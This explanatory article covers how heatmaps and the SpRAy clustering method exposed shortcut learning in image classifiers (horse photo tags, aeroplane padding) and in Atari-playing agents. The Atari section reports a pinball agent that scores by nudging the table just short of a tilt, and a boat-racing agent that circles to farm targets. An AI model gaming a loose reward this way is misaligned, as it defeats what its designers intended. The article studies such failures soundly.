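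The two columns are also not perfectly comparable. Bach and colleagues point out that the box around a climbing aeroplane contains a lot of sky, and relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the object. The Fisher vector heatmaps are blurrier, so some of an object's relevance spills outside its box and raises the ratio. The team also used different LRP rules for the two models. These factors could easily explain a difference of a few hundredths, but they could not plausibly explain one as large as 1.08 against 0.28 for boats.

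### Why did the two models differ?

One of the three reasons Lapuschkin and colleagues give is the spatial pyramid, which has the Fisher vector model summarise each part of the picture separately. The bottom left quarter therefore has its own block of numbers in the final vector. A tag that keeps appearing there affects the same block every time, and training can give that block large weights without changing how the model treats similar edges elsewhere. Water along the bottom of boat pictures would have the same effect.

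The VOC 2007 training set has only a few hundred horse pictures, many of them from the same website or from horse shows, so a model has little chance to learn that horses also appear without tags and hurdles.

The last reason is the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras, sorrels (reddish-brown horses), several breeds of cat and many other things that overlap with the VOC labels. On this account, the network already had good detectors for horse-like shapes, and fine-tuning on VOC pictures only had to connect them to the new labels.

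The 2015 paper emphasised depth more, arguing that the Fisher vector model used context to make up for its shallow structure, while the network recognised objects well enough not to need it. A comparison of three networks on ImageNet pictures gives this some support. GoogLeNet, the deepest and most accurate, used less context than CaffeNet and the third network. But the networks also differed in their layer types, which Bach and colleagues say may have mattered too.

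All of these explanations are plausible, and the horse comparison doesn't show which is correct because the two models differed in several ways. They had different architectures, and only the network had trained on ImageNet. The network's VOC pictures came from the 2012 edition, and if tags were rarer among those horses, they were less useful for recognizing them. Its input pictures were also smaller, with a longer side of 256 pixels against up to 480 for the Fisher vector model, so the lettering of a tag could be about half the size. Bach and colleagues suggest that low resolution made the wool of sheep harder for the network to detect, and the same could be true of small print.

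Later experiments make it unlikely that a deep architecture alone prevents the problem. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on five classes from VOC 2007. It reached 78 percent accuracy on the test images, and its explanation maps for horses highlighted the source tag in the bottom left corner.

Another group also saw the Clever Hans effect for horses in VGG-16, a deeper network than CaffeNet, after changing its 1,000 outputs to 20 and training it on VOC pictures (*How Much Can I Trust You?*, 2020). In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), they tested how stable the effect was by sampling many slightly different versions of a network trained on VOC 2007 and making a heatmap for each. In two horse photographs, the watermark received high relevance in 95 percent of the heatmaps, so the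 effect did not depend on one particular set of weights.

These results give some reason to suspect the 2007 photographs, although the later networks also differed from CaffeNet in other ways. They do not settle what role ImageNet played. Pre-training on it may well have given CaffeNet better horse detectors, but it does not necessarily stop a model from relying on watermarks. Many ImageNet pictures carry watermarks, and Bykov, Müller and Höhne warn in *Mark My Words* (2023) that networks trained on these pictures can learn to detect them. A network could therefore already have a watermark detector when fine-tuning begins.

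Separating the causes would require models that differ in one respect at a time. Training CaffeNet on the 2007 photographs, once from scratch and once after pre-training on ImageNet, would test the effect of pre-training. Fine-tuning the pre-trained version on the 2012 photographs as well would test the effect of the edition, and training a Fisher vector model without the strips and quarters would test the effect of the spatial pyramid.

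## How does clustering heatmaps expose strategies that nobody was looking for?

Bach and colleagues found the source tag by following up an odd-looking heatmap of a horse photograph. Samek and colleagues write that researchers made discoveries of this kind "rather accidentally", and that reading heatmaps one by one is too laborious for large datasets. The VOC 2007 test set alone has 4,952 images, and a model can produce a heatmap of each image for each of the 20 classes, or 99,040 in all. A computer would generate them in about eight minutes at the speed Samek and colleagues measured for VGG-16, but a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 275 hours. ImageNet has more than a hundred times as many images.

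Inspecting heatmaps by eye takes time, and Anders and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how perceptive the examiner is and how well they know the subject. A bright patch in the corner of one heatmap could be noise, and it becomes suspicious only when the examiner remembers seeing it in dozens of others. Examiners can also overlook what they don't expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that people who checked the VOC photographs missed the tags because they were looking at the horses.

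A researcher could save time by averaging all the heatmaps of a class, but a cue that occurs in only a few images may vanish in the average. A researcher could also measure how strongly the model reacts to a chosen concept, such as stripes, using pictures with and without it, but Anders and colleagues note that this works only for concepts someone has thought to test.

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to get around these problems. It groups similar heatmaps, so a person only needs to look at a few from each group. If a model recognises many horses by a tag, the heatmaps for those horses should resemble each other and end up in the same group, even if nobody knows about the tag.

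### From heatmaps to a graph

SpRAy analyzes one model, and usually one class, at a time. For the horse class, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed an LRP heatmap for every test image containing a horse. Samek and colleagues note that other explanation methods, such as occlusion or integrated gradients, would also work in principle.

The team next shrank each heatmap by dividing it into a 20 by 20 grid and adding up the relevance in every cell, which left 400 numbers. This speeds up the analysis and makes heatmaps of different shapes comparable. It also makes small shifts matter less, because two tags a few pixels apart mostly fall in the same cells. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave qualitatively the same results.

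The algorithm then finds each heatmap's k nearest neighbours, which are the k heatmaps whose 400 numbers are closest to its own. It links two heatmaps if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, producing a graph, or a network of points joined by links. The team set k to log(n), where n is the number of heatmaps. For the 274 horse images, k is five or six if the logarithm is natural.

These settings follow von Luxburg's advice in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) to try nearest-neighbour graphs first and to start with log(n) neighbours for very large graphs. Von Luxburg warns that such rules have no firm theoretical basis and that the clusters can be quite sensitive to them. With too few neighbours, the graph breaks into pieces, and the algorithm returns those pieces as clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues got very similar results when they weighted the links by distance instead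 of equally.

To find groups in the graph, spectral clustering turns it into a matrix. The matrix W has a 1 for every pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting one from the other gives the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers f(1), …, f(n), one for each heatmap, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by L. The factor by which L scales the list is the eigenvalue λ, and for this matrix it equals

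λ = (sum of [f(i) − f(j)]² over all links) / (sum of f(i)² over all heatmaps)

The eigenvalue is therefore low when linked heatmaps have similar numbers. One eigenvalue is always 0, because giving every heatmap the same number leaves no differences. If the graph has two unconnected groups, each group can have its own number without creating a difference across any link, so there is a second eigenvalue of 0. Von Luxburg proves that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected groups.

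### A worked example with six heatmaps

Suppose a class has only six images. Heatmaps A, B and C highlight a source tag, heatmaps D, E and F highlight a horse and rider, and k is 2. Each heatmap's two nearest neighbours are the other two of its own kind, so the graph consists of two separate triangles. Each row of L has a 2 on the diagonal, a −1 for each of the two linked heatmaps, and a 0 everywhere else.

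The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two triangles. The value 3 belongs to lists whose numbers differ within a triangle. For example, the list 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has squared differences of 4, 1 and 1 across the links, and its squares add up to 2, which gives 6 / 2 = 3.

Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. Suppose the rider in photograph C also receives some relevance, so that D replaces B as one of C's two nearest neighbours. C is still one of B's nearest neighbours, so B and C stay linked. The only change to the graph is a new link between C and D. The table shows how this link changes the eigenvalues, listed in order of size.

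| Graph | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| With a link between C and D | 0 | 0.44 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.56 |
| With the link, normalised | 0 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.63 |

The graph is now in one piece, so only one eigenvalue is exactly 0. But the second is still close to 0, and the largest jump, from 0.44 to 3, comes right after it. This jump is the eigengap, and its position after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters.

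The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.44 shows which heatmaps belong together. Up to scale, its entries for A to F are 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1. The entries are positive for the tag heatmaps and negative for the others, and those for C and D are closest to zero because C and D are linked to each other. When there are more clusters, the algorithm uses several eigenvectors, which give each heatmap a short list of coordinates. A simple method such as k-means then sorts the heatmaps into clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

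In the actual analysis, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry of L by the square root of the product of the two heatmaps' link counts. This let them compare classes with different numbers of images. The last row of the table gives the normalised eigenvalues for the example, and the largest gap is still after the second eigenvalue.

The eigengap is a rule of thumb, with no fixed threshold for how large a gap must be to count. To illustrate it, the team recreated one of von Luxburg's demonstrations, drawing random points around four centres at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four groups did not overlap and the first four eigenvalues were exactly 0. At 0.4 the groups overlapped a little but the gap after the fourth eigenvalue was still clear, and at 0.8 it had disappeared. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal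 Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that SpRAy includes no statistical test for a whole dataset.

An optional last step is to plot the heatmaps with t-SNE, which represents each heatmap as a dot on a plane and generally places similar ones close together. The plot helps people see how many groups there are and choose examples to inspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues stress that it is not strictly part of the analysis. They calculated the plot's distances from the same links they used for the clustering, so agreement between the plot and the clusters offers some reassurance about the calculation but is not independent evidence that the groups are real.

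### Four ways of recognising a horse

The team already knew about the source tag when they ran SpRAy on the horse images, so this was a check on whether the method would find it. The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four strategies:

- In one cluster, the relevance was on the horse and rider.
- In another, it was on the source tag in portrait-format pictures.
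- A separate cluster contained landscape-format pictures with relevance on the source tag.
- The remaining cluster contained pictures in which the model relied on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

The tag probably formed two clusters because every heatmap was shrunk to the same square grid. This distorts portrait and landscape pictures differently, so a tag of the same size covers different cells. Both clusters represent the same strategy, but a person had to recognize this.

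In the t-SNE plot, two of the four groups, the tag clusters, stood apart, while the hurdle pictures were part of the main cloud. This may be why there were two gaps, one for the three separate clouds and one for the further split between hurdles and horses. The tag clusters are separate whether one counts three groups or four.

SpRAy sorts images automatically, but it returns only the groups. People had to look at the pictures and heatmaps to find out that the classifier relied on tags in one group and hurdles in another, and to decide that a tag is a bad reason to classify an image as a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", though elsewhere in the paper they more accurately call it semi-automated.

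The researchers also clustered the photographs themselves to find out whether the heatmap clusters came from the model or from similarities between the photographs. The largest gap was after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. Photographs with similar colours and layout lay close together. The deep network's heatmaps also formed a single cluster, arranged by whether a horse and rider dominated the foreground or other things in the picture counted against the label.

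The comparison with the photographs is a little one-sided, because the team also shrank the photographs to 20 by 20 pixels, and a small line of text would hardly be visible at that size. The tag remains prominent in a shrunken heatmap because the model gives it so much relevance. The comparison with the deep network is fairer because it used the same procedure on heatmaps of the same photographs, and the tag clusters appeared only for the model that relied on the tag.

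### Why comparing accuracy points to the wrong classes

Researchers can also study a model's behaviour across a whole dataset without heatmaps, by recording what it gets right and wrong. Rajalingham and colleagues did this in 2018 to compare the vision of humans, rhesus macaques and deep networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues did the same with their two VOC models to see whether it would reveal the same problems as SpRAy.

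The researchers first compared the average precision of the Fisher vector model and the neural network for each class. The biggest differences were in classes such as birds, dogs and sheep. On dogs, for example, the Fisher vector model scored 42.28 percent and the network 76.17 percent. The two models had similar scores on horses, boats and aeroplanes, where SpRAy had found suspicious strategies, so someone using this comparison to decide where to look would have started with other classes.

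The researchers also sorted the horse images by brightness, by the share of the picture that the horse's bounding box covered, and by the shape of the box, which is a rough guide to the animal's pose. They then measured how many horses each model found in every group. Both models did better when the horse was reasonably large and the box was upright, and the network found every horse in the group with the tallest, narrowest boxes. These results help show which pictures are easy, but they give no hint of a source tag.

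Comparing accuracy on images with and without the tag did reveal its effect, but the team could make that comparison only because they already knew about the tag. So accuracy is useful for confirming a suspected cue but poor for finding one. It can also mislead when two properties of the images occur together, as the hurdles and the jumping pose did. Lapuschkin and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. SpRAy can distinguish two models that give identical answers if their heatmaps differ.

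### The padded borders of aeroplane photographs

After checking the method on horses, the team applied it to all twenty classes and ranked them by the second eigenvalue, because a low value means that the heatmaps almost fall into separate groups. For most classes, this value was well above 0 and the following eigenvalues rose in even steps, which suggests that the heatmaps form one connected cloud. For the Fisher vector model, horses had the lowest second eigenvalue and boats the next lowest, while cars came third with a noticeably higher value. The boat heatmaps contained one or two loosely connected smaller clusters, in which the relevance was on the water.

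The deep network's heatmaps for aeroplanes ranked third, and several of the gaps between the smallest eigenvalues were unusually large. The photographs might partly explain this, since they divide into aeroplanes flying in a clear blue sky and aeroplanes on the ground at airports. But one small cluster of heatmaps from the blue-sky group showed strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture, where there was no aeroplane.

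Those edges were padding. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had extended each photograph to a 256-pixel square by repeating its edge pixels, then cropped it to the central 227 by 227 pixels. A landscape photograph in the common 4:3 format gets 32 extra rows at the top and 32 at the bottom, and about 18 of each remain after the crop. These rows are plain blue stripes if the photograph shows an aeroplane in a clear sky, but usually streaks of many colours if it shows a street or a living room.

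Unlike the source tag, which was in the original photographs, the padding came from the processing, so nobody could have found the padding by looking through the VOC collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand and still missed it.

The network with the padding problem was the one the paper had first presented as sound, because it ignored the source tag. An earlier part of the paper says the network "shows none of these shortcomings", meaning the reliance on tags and water. The researchers had only established that it did not share the shortcuts they had found in the other model, but a reader could easily take the statement to mean that it had none.

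### Six ways to make a picture square

The team tested whether the network used the border by preparing the test images in six ways and comparing its output for "aeroplane". The table describes the methods and their average effect on pictures of aeroplanes.

| Method | What fills the square | Output for aeroplane pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Copy border | Repeated edge pixels, as in training | Baseline |
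| Sky blue | A single shade of blue sampled from a test image | Lower, but by less than with cropping |
| Mirror | A reflection of the picture | Lower |
| Crop | Nothing, since only the largest central square is kept | Lower |
| Random colour | A single colour, chosen at random | Lower, by considerably more than with sky blue |
| Random noise | Random pixel values | Lowest |

Every change lowered the average output, and the sizes of the drops are consistent with a network that relies on a smooth, sky-coloured edge. Noise, which is the least smooth, lowered the output most. A random colour is smooth but usually the wrong colour, and it lowered the output less. Sky blue lowered it considerably less than a random colour did. In two example pictures, sky blue raised the output slightly above the baseline and strengthened the relevance on the border, or created it where there had been none.

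The aeroplane pictures alone would not show whether the network relied on the copied borders. It had trained on pictures with such borders, so any other kind might have lowered its output just by being unfamiliar. Cropping also cuts off part of the scene and enlarges the rest, so its effect may have little to do with the border.

A second experiment tested whether the unfamiliarity of the borders could explain the results. The team applied the same six methods to all the test images without aeroplanes and again measured the output for "aeroplane". Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it, but padding with a suitable plain colour raised it noticeably. Blue stripes are no more familiar around a sofa than around an aeroplane, so if unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, they should have lowered the output here too. The network must have been treating the plain border as evidence for an aeroplane.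 The experiment uses the same logic as adding the source tag to the picture of a Ferrari, but with thousands of pictures.

They then divided the pictures without aeroplanes by format. About 3,800 were landscape and needed padding at the top and bottom, while about 900 were portrait and needed it on the left and right. Plain padding raised the aeroplane output more at the top and bottom than at the sides. Likewise, the heatmaps of the aeroplane pictures showed strong relevance along the upper and lower edges and only weak relevance at the sides.

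Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference to how people photograph aeroplanes. Pointing the camera upwards leaves out trees and roofs, so the top and bottom of the picture are often empty sky. The format of the training pictures may also have contributed, because if most aeroplane photographs were in landscape format, the network would have seen blue stripes mainly at the top and bottom. The landscape and portrait groups also contain different pictures, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Padding the same pictures both ways would have been a cleaner test.

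### How much did the network depend on the border?

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the border was a consistent cue for aeroplanes but did not dominate the network's decisions. When they replaced the copied border with noise, the relevance at the edge disappeared and the output fell steeply. The centre of the heatmap, where the aeroplane was, barely changed. The network's low outside-to-inside ratio for aeroplanes also fits this conclusion.

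The steep fall with noise probably exaggerates the border's contribution, because noise both removes the smooth edge and adds something that the network treats as evidence against an aeroplane. A fairer measure would be the loss of average precision when the border gives no evidence for or against an aeroplane. The padding experiments measured changes in the output score, and a lower score does not necessarily put an aeroplane below other pictures in the ranking.

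The Fisher vector model's reliance on the source tag was more serious, because removing the tag from a horse photograph made the model miss the horse. The padding problem is more likely to cause false alarms. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network could report many aeroplanes that are not there when a camera is pointed at the sky. They did not test the network on pictures of empty sky, but its results for pictures without aeroplanes make the warning plausible.

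The repair could be simple, since developers can choose a different kind of padding and retrain the network, but they would have to check the new version too. In some of the test pictures, the network reacted strongly to the line where two plain areas met, and the researchers wondered what role the padding used in its earlier training on ImageNet had played. Mirror padding would avoid plain stripes in many pictures, but not in those where the edge is already plain, such as a clear sky.

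The Fisher vector model's reliance on open sky in aeroplane pictures was visible in the t-SNE plot on close inspection, but less apparent in the eigenvalues. A researcher who looked only at classes with large eigengaps could have missed it.

### Later ways of grouping heatmaps

Researchers still use SpRAy, and much of the procedure is unchanged. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, a 2025 paper, follows the same sequence of LRP, shrinking, spectral clustering, eigengaps and t-SNE. It clusters the scans as well as the heatmaps, after reducing both to a resolution of 2 millimetres. Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of Atari games, where the clusters matched phases of play, and Anders and colleagues extended it to ImageNet. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label images for methods that correct a model, and know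 of no other broadly suitable way to do this except labelling by hand.

Some newer methods group heatmaps to study a cue that researchers already suspect. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, train two extra models to compare with the one being examined. One learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, is roughly balanced. The other learns to predict the attribute itself. If the examined model's heatmap resembles the attribute model's, even after allowing for what both share with the balanced model, the examined model is probably using the attribute as a shortcut.

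They calculate this resemblance region by region for each image and then group the resulting maps. K-means puts each image in one group, while non-negative matrix factorisation allows an image to show several patterns at once. Across five datasets, including photographs of faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, they found that one dataset can contain several shortcut patterns with different error rates. An average over the whole dataset would have merged them.

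This approach provides more information than SpRAy about each group, including how its heatmaps relate to the suspected attribute, but it requires researchers to name that attribute in advance and have labels for it. They could use it to check whether an X-ray model relies on a patient's sex. It would not have revealed the blue stripes on the aeroplane pictures, because nobody had thought of labelling padding.

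## Did the Atari agents cheat, and what did their heatmaps add?

The horse and aeroplane models labelled single photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues also made heatmaps for agents (programs that choose one action after another) that played the Atari games Video Pinball and Breakout. Both agents scored above human level, but the pinball agent played so oddly that the researchers asked whether it was cheating.

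Each agent was a deep Q-network, which learns from the game score alone. The network receives the last four frames of the game and outputs a number, called a Q-value, for every possible action. The Q-value estimates how many points will follow if the agent takes that action now. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but one time in ten it takes a random one. It stores what happened in a replay memory. Training repeatedly draws samples from this memory and moves the Q-value of each action taken closer to

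reward just received + γ × (highest Q-value in the next situation)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, so later points count for less. A move that earns no points but leads to a promising situation therefore also gets a higher Q-value. Over many repetitions, credit for a reward passes back to moves the agent made long before it.

### Pinball without flippers

Pinball players use flippers at the bottom of the table to stop the ball from falling out. They can also nudge the table, but the game penalises too much nudging as a "tilt". The trained agent ignored the flippers and steered the ball entirely by nudging, always stopping short of a tilt.

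| Stage | Play | Where the relevance was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent nudged the ball towards a pipe at the top right. | The ball and the pipe |
| 2 | The ball went through the pipe exactly four times, scoring each time. The fourth pass earned an extra ball. | Icons at the bottom of the screen, which change with each pass |
| 3 | The screen flashed, and the agent nudged the ball to the left. | A pipe at the top left, and no longer the icons |
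| 4 | The ball went back and forth through the left pipe, scoring each time. | The ball and the left pipe |

This order of play makes sense because, after the fourth pass, the right pipe gives no more extra balls until the player loses one. The left pipe gives the same points per pass and also raises a bonus that the game adds to the score when the player loses the ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the agent could keep scoring this way indefinitely, although in the game they recorded, the ball eventually bounced away and the agent had to regain control of it.

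### Breakout and the missing ball

In Breakout, the agent used a strategy that human players also use. At first, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, and the paddle received some only briefly, when the ball was coming down close to it. Once the ball had sped up, the agent aimed at the leftmost column of bricks, and relevance appeared there too. The agent then dug a tunnel through the wall and sent the ball through it to bounce above the bricks, where points come quickly. After that, the area above the wall kept its relevance even while the ball was below.

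The same agent sometimes failed to launch a new ball after losing one late in the game, although this takes only a press of the "fire" button. In one recorded example, the agent had followed the ball to the right until the paddle was half hidden at the edge of the screen. It then kept choosing "right" because the move changed nothing on the screen and the network kept receiving the same input. Only a random action could have ended the deadlock, and the researchers had switched off random actions for this recording.

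The deadlock was visible without heatmaps, but they gave a clue to its cause. The paddle's relevance peaked about ten steps before the deadlock and then fell almost to nothing, so the paddle's position was no longer contributing much to the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the agent had too little training on walls with almost no bricks left.

### How relevance changed during training

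To find out when the tunnel strategy developed, the team trained the network six times from scratch and saved 200 stages of each run. Early networks play too badly to dig tunnels, so their own games would have given the researchers no tunnel to measure. The team therefore recorded a game by a fully trained network, took 500 frames from its early phase and 500 from its late phase, and showed the same frames to every saved network. For each object, they calculated

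relative relevance = (share of the frame's relevance on the object) / (share of the frame's area that the object covers)

An object that covers 1 percent of the frame and receives 5 percent of the relevance scores 5.

The ball gained relevance first, before the networks could play even moderately well. The paddle followed a few stages later. The tunnel began to gain relevance after about 40 stages and levelled off at around stage 80. One would expect this order, because the ball's movement affects the score at once, the paddle affects it only later by keeping the ball in play, and a tunnel takes many moves to dig.

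The team also varied the network's design. When they removed one of its two final layers, which turn detected patterns into Q-values, the ball and paddle still gained relevance early but the tunnel never did, and the agent missed about one ball in four. A network with two pattern-detecting layers instead of three took about five stages longer to respond to the ball and paddle, but it later responded to the tunnel too. A larger replay memory delayed the shift to the tunnel, probably because poorly played early games stayed in it longer. A developer could use such curves to judge which part of a weak agent needs work, which they could not tell from the score alone.

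### SpRAy on recorded games

The researchers recorded about 95 seconds of each game, which gave more than 900 heatmaps per game, and clustered them much as they had clustered the heatmaps for the horse photographs. The Breakout heatmaps formed two or three clusters. The largest came from the early part of the game, when the wall was mostly intact, and a clearly separate one came from the end, when the agent was keeping the ball above the wall.

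The pinball heatmaps formed three clusters. One covered play around the right pipe, which took up about 30 percent of the time. The other two covered play around the left pipe, one with the ball high and one with it low, and together took up about half the time.

Clustering the game frames produced many small groups, mostly of moments close together in time. Clustering the heatmaps produced fewer groups that were easier to interpret, because the heatmaps left out screen changes that did not affect the network's output. But the researchers had already seen these phases of play by watching the games, so this was a check on SpRAy rather than a discovery. The clusters also did not indicate that anything was wrong with the pinball strategy.

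### Is nudging a Clever Hans strategy?

Lapuschkin and colleagues say the pinball agent kept to the rules of the game and did what its training rewarded. Its play may still look like cheating to people, who often share an unwritten idea of fair play that the reward did not include. Elsewhere in the paper, they group nudging with the source tag and the padded border as examples of "Clever Hans" or otherwise undesired behaviour, though the horse classifier and the pinball agent had different faults.

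A source tag merely accompanies horses, so the classifier misses horses without the tag and fails at its stated task. Nudging actually causes the ball to score, so the pinball agent's points were real, and it would keep earning them in any copy of the same game. The fault lay in the objective, because a high score did not require playing pinball as the designers intended. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a similar case, an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared.

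The two faults also need different fixes. More varied horse photographs would weaken the link between tag and label, but more practice at Video Pinball would probably make the agent better at nudging. To stop the nudging, its developers would have to change the reward or the tilt rule.

"Clever Hans predictor" fits the horse classifier but not the pinball agent, at least if the agent's job is to score points in this game. The term would fit better if the job were to play on a real table. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a physical machine would tilt after a few strong movements. The lenient tilt rule would then be a quirk of the training environment, and a strategy that depended on it would fail elsewhere, much as relying on the tag does.

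Agents playing Pong offer a closer parallel to the horse Hans. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that high-scoring deep-learning agents could not even catch the ball once the opponent was invisible, although it was still playing. The agents had been relying on the opponent's paddle much as Hans relied on the questioner's head.

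### Were the heatmaps necessary?

Anyone who watches the game can see the nudging. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that watching can reveal something about an agent's strategy, but they argue that heatmaps make it much easier to understand. In their view, one game with heatmaps is enough to show that the agent ignores the flippers, while a viewer without heatmaps would have to watch many more games to be sure.

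Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) provide some independent support for this. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, they used saliency maps, which are images that show which pixels matter to a model, and found that the maps helped non-experts reason about what Atari agents were doing.

The flippers are not the best example, though, because the software can log every action, and counting the button presses would show whether the agent ever used them. The heatmaps also show that the flippers had little influence on the agent's other moves. With the source tag, there was much less behaviour to observe, because the classifier only gave each photograph a score.

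Heatmaps of a Q-network are also harder to interpret than those of an image classifier. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a Q-value reflects both how good the current situation is and how good the action is. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the fully trained network's Q-values for different actions were nearly equal most of the time and diverged mainly when a falling ball was low enough that the paddle had to respond.

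Suppose the best action has a Q-value of 10 and the worst has 9.8. LRP divides the whole 10 among the pixels, but the choice of action depended on a difference of at most 0.2. The relevance above the wall in Breakout could therefore mean that the network predicted many points because a tunnel was open, and not, as the researchers interpreted it, that the agent was aiming there.

### Testing the explanations by changing the game

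Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain the behavior of game-playing agents. Only three of the claims came with any experimental evidence. They then tested some claims of their own using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters edit the state of the game.

One claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area of the saliency map should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not produce a mirrored map either. Because the bright area depended heavily on the tunnel's position, seeing it in one place was not good evidence that the agent had a general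 strategy of aiming at tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues also found that in the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Tampering with the score made the agent play worse, and how much worse depended on the type of tampering, but the score's saliency followed almost the same course each time. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them.

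These results do not directly refute the Breakout findings of Lapuschkin and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues studied a different type of agent, A2C, and did not use LRP. In the tunnel test they measured how the maps changed, not where the agent sent the ball. The maps may have been accurate if the network had learned to respond to a gap in one particular place. The mistake would then be describing that response as a strategy of aiming at tunnels.

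The criticism still applies to the 2019 study. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the tunnel's relevance only in the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks, so they could not tell whether the agent was responding to the tunnel or to that part of the screen. They edited the horse photographs to confirm what the heatmaps suggested, but they report no similar test for the Atari agents, such as moving the tunnel or hiding the flippers.

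In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism by combining LRP with tests of behaviour. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning methods. About 60 percent of the relevance fell on the bricks in deep Q-networks and the closely related QR-DQN, compared with about 20 percent in A2C and PPO.

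The team then changed the colour of the bricks. The scores of the two Q-learning methods fell sharply, by nearly 100 percent in the worst case, while the other two methods played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which had received little relevance, made no measurable difference to any method's score. Three other kinds of saliency map also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

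Pong gave a similar result. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained agents on versions of the game with one or two balls, then forced them to choose which of two balls to hit. The agents' preferences matched the balls' relative relevance. Some agents still went for a ball that had never earned them points, and the relevance maps had shown that they were not ignoring it.

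Relevance can therefore predict which objects an agent depends on, but it doesn't show how the agent uses them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) note that maps of Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles. This looks like sensible play and doesn't reveal that the agent is using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. They argue that only changing the game can expose such a shortcut. They tested agents on altered versions of 17 games, and most of the alterations made the game simpler. Every type of agent scored markedly lower overall, whereas people coped well with such changes.

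Researchers still have to decide what to change, and a heatmap can help. In Pong, the heatmap highlighted only three objects, including the opponent's paddle, so a researcher who hid each one in turn would have found the problem.

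## Where else have these methods found Clever Hans predictors?

The horse, boat and aeroplane shortcuts came from two models and a benchmark of about 10,000 photographs. Researchers have since searched ImageNet, medical scans, photographs of faces, pictures from factory inspection, and large pre-trained models that other developers build on. Some of the artifacts they report were already in the data, but they planted others so that they would know what a method should find. They have not tested every suspected shortcut by intervention, and a few that looked obvious in the heatmaps mattered very little.

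### Scaling SpRAy up to a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for twenty classes, is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so Anders and colleagues replaced this step with a score. For a given way of dividing a class into clusters, the team took the heatmaps' coordinates from the spectral clustering and calculated

R = (spread between the cluster averages) / (spread within the clusters)

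along the directions in which the clusters separate best, a technique called Fisher discriminant analysis. Nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, so they repeated the calculation for several numbers and averaged the results into a single score for the class, τ.

In the earlier example with six heatmaps, the coordinates were 1, 1 and 0.56 for two tag heatmaps and their less typical neighbour, and −0.56, −1 and −1 for the horse-and-rider group. The squared distances of the two cluster averages from the overall average add up to 1.46. The squared distances of the heatmaps from their own cluster's average add up to 0.26, so R, the ratio of these sums, is about 5.6. If the six coordinates were evenly spaced from 1 to −1, the same split would give an R of about 1.1.

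The team first tried the score on artifacts they had planted. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. In each version they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit, then trained a small network on that version. To see whether a network had learned to rely on the colour, they coloured every validation image and counted the network's mistakes.

Six of the ten digits had a high τ. For five of them, accuracy fell from 98 or 99 percent on clean images to below 30 percent on coloured ones, so τ had correctly identified networks that relied on the colour. The network for the sixth, the digit 1, was much less affected by the colour. τ clearly missed the digit 8, where it was close to zero even though the network tended to classify coloured digits as eights.

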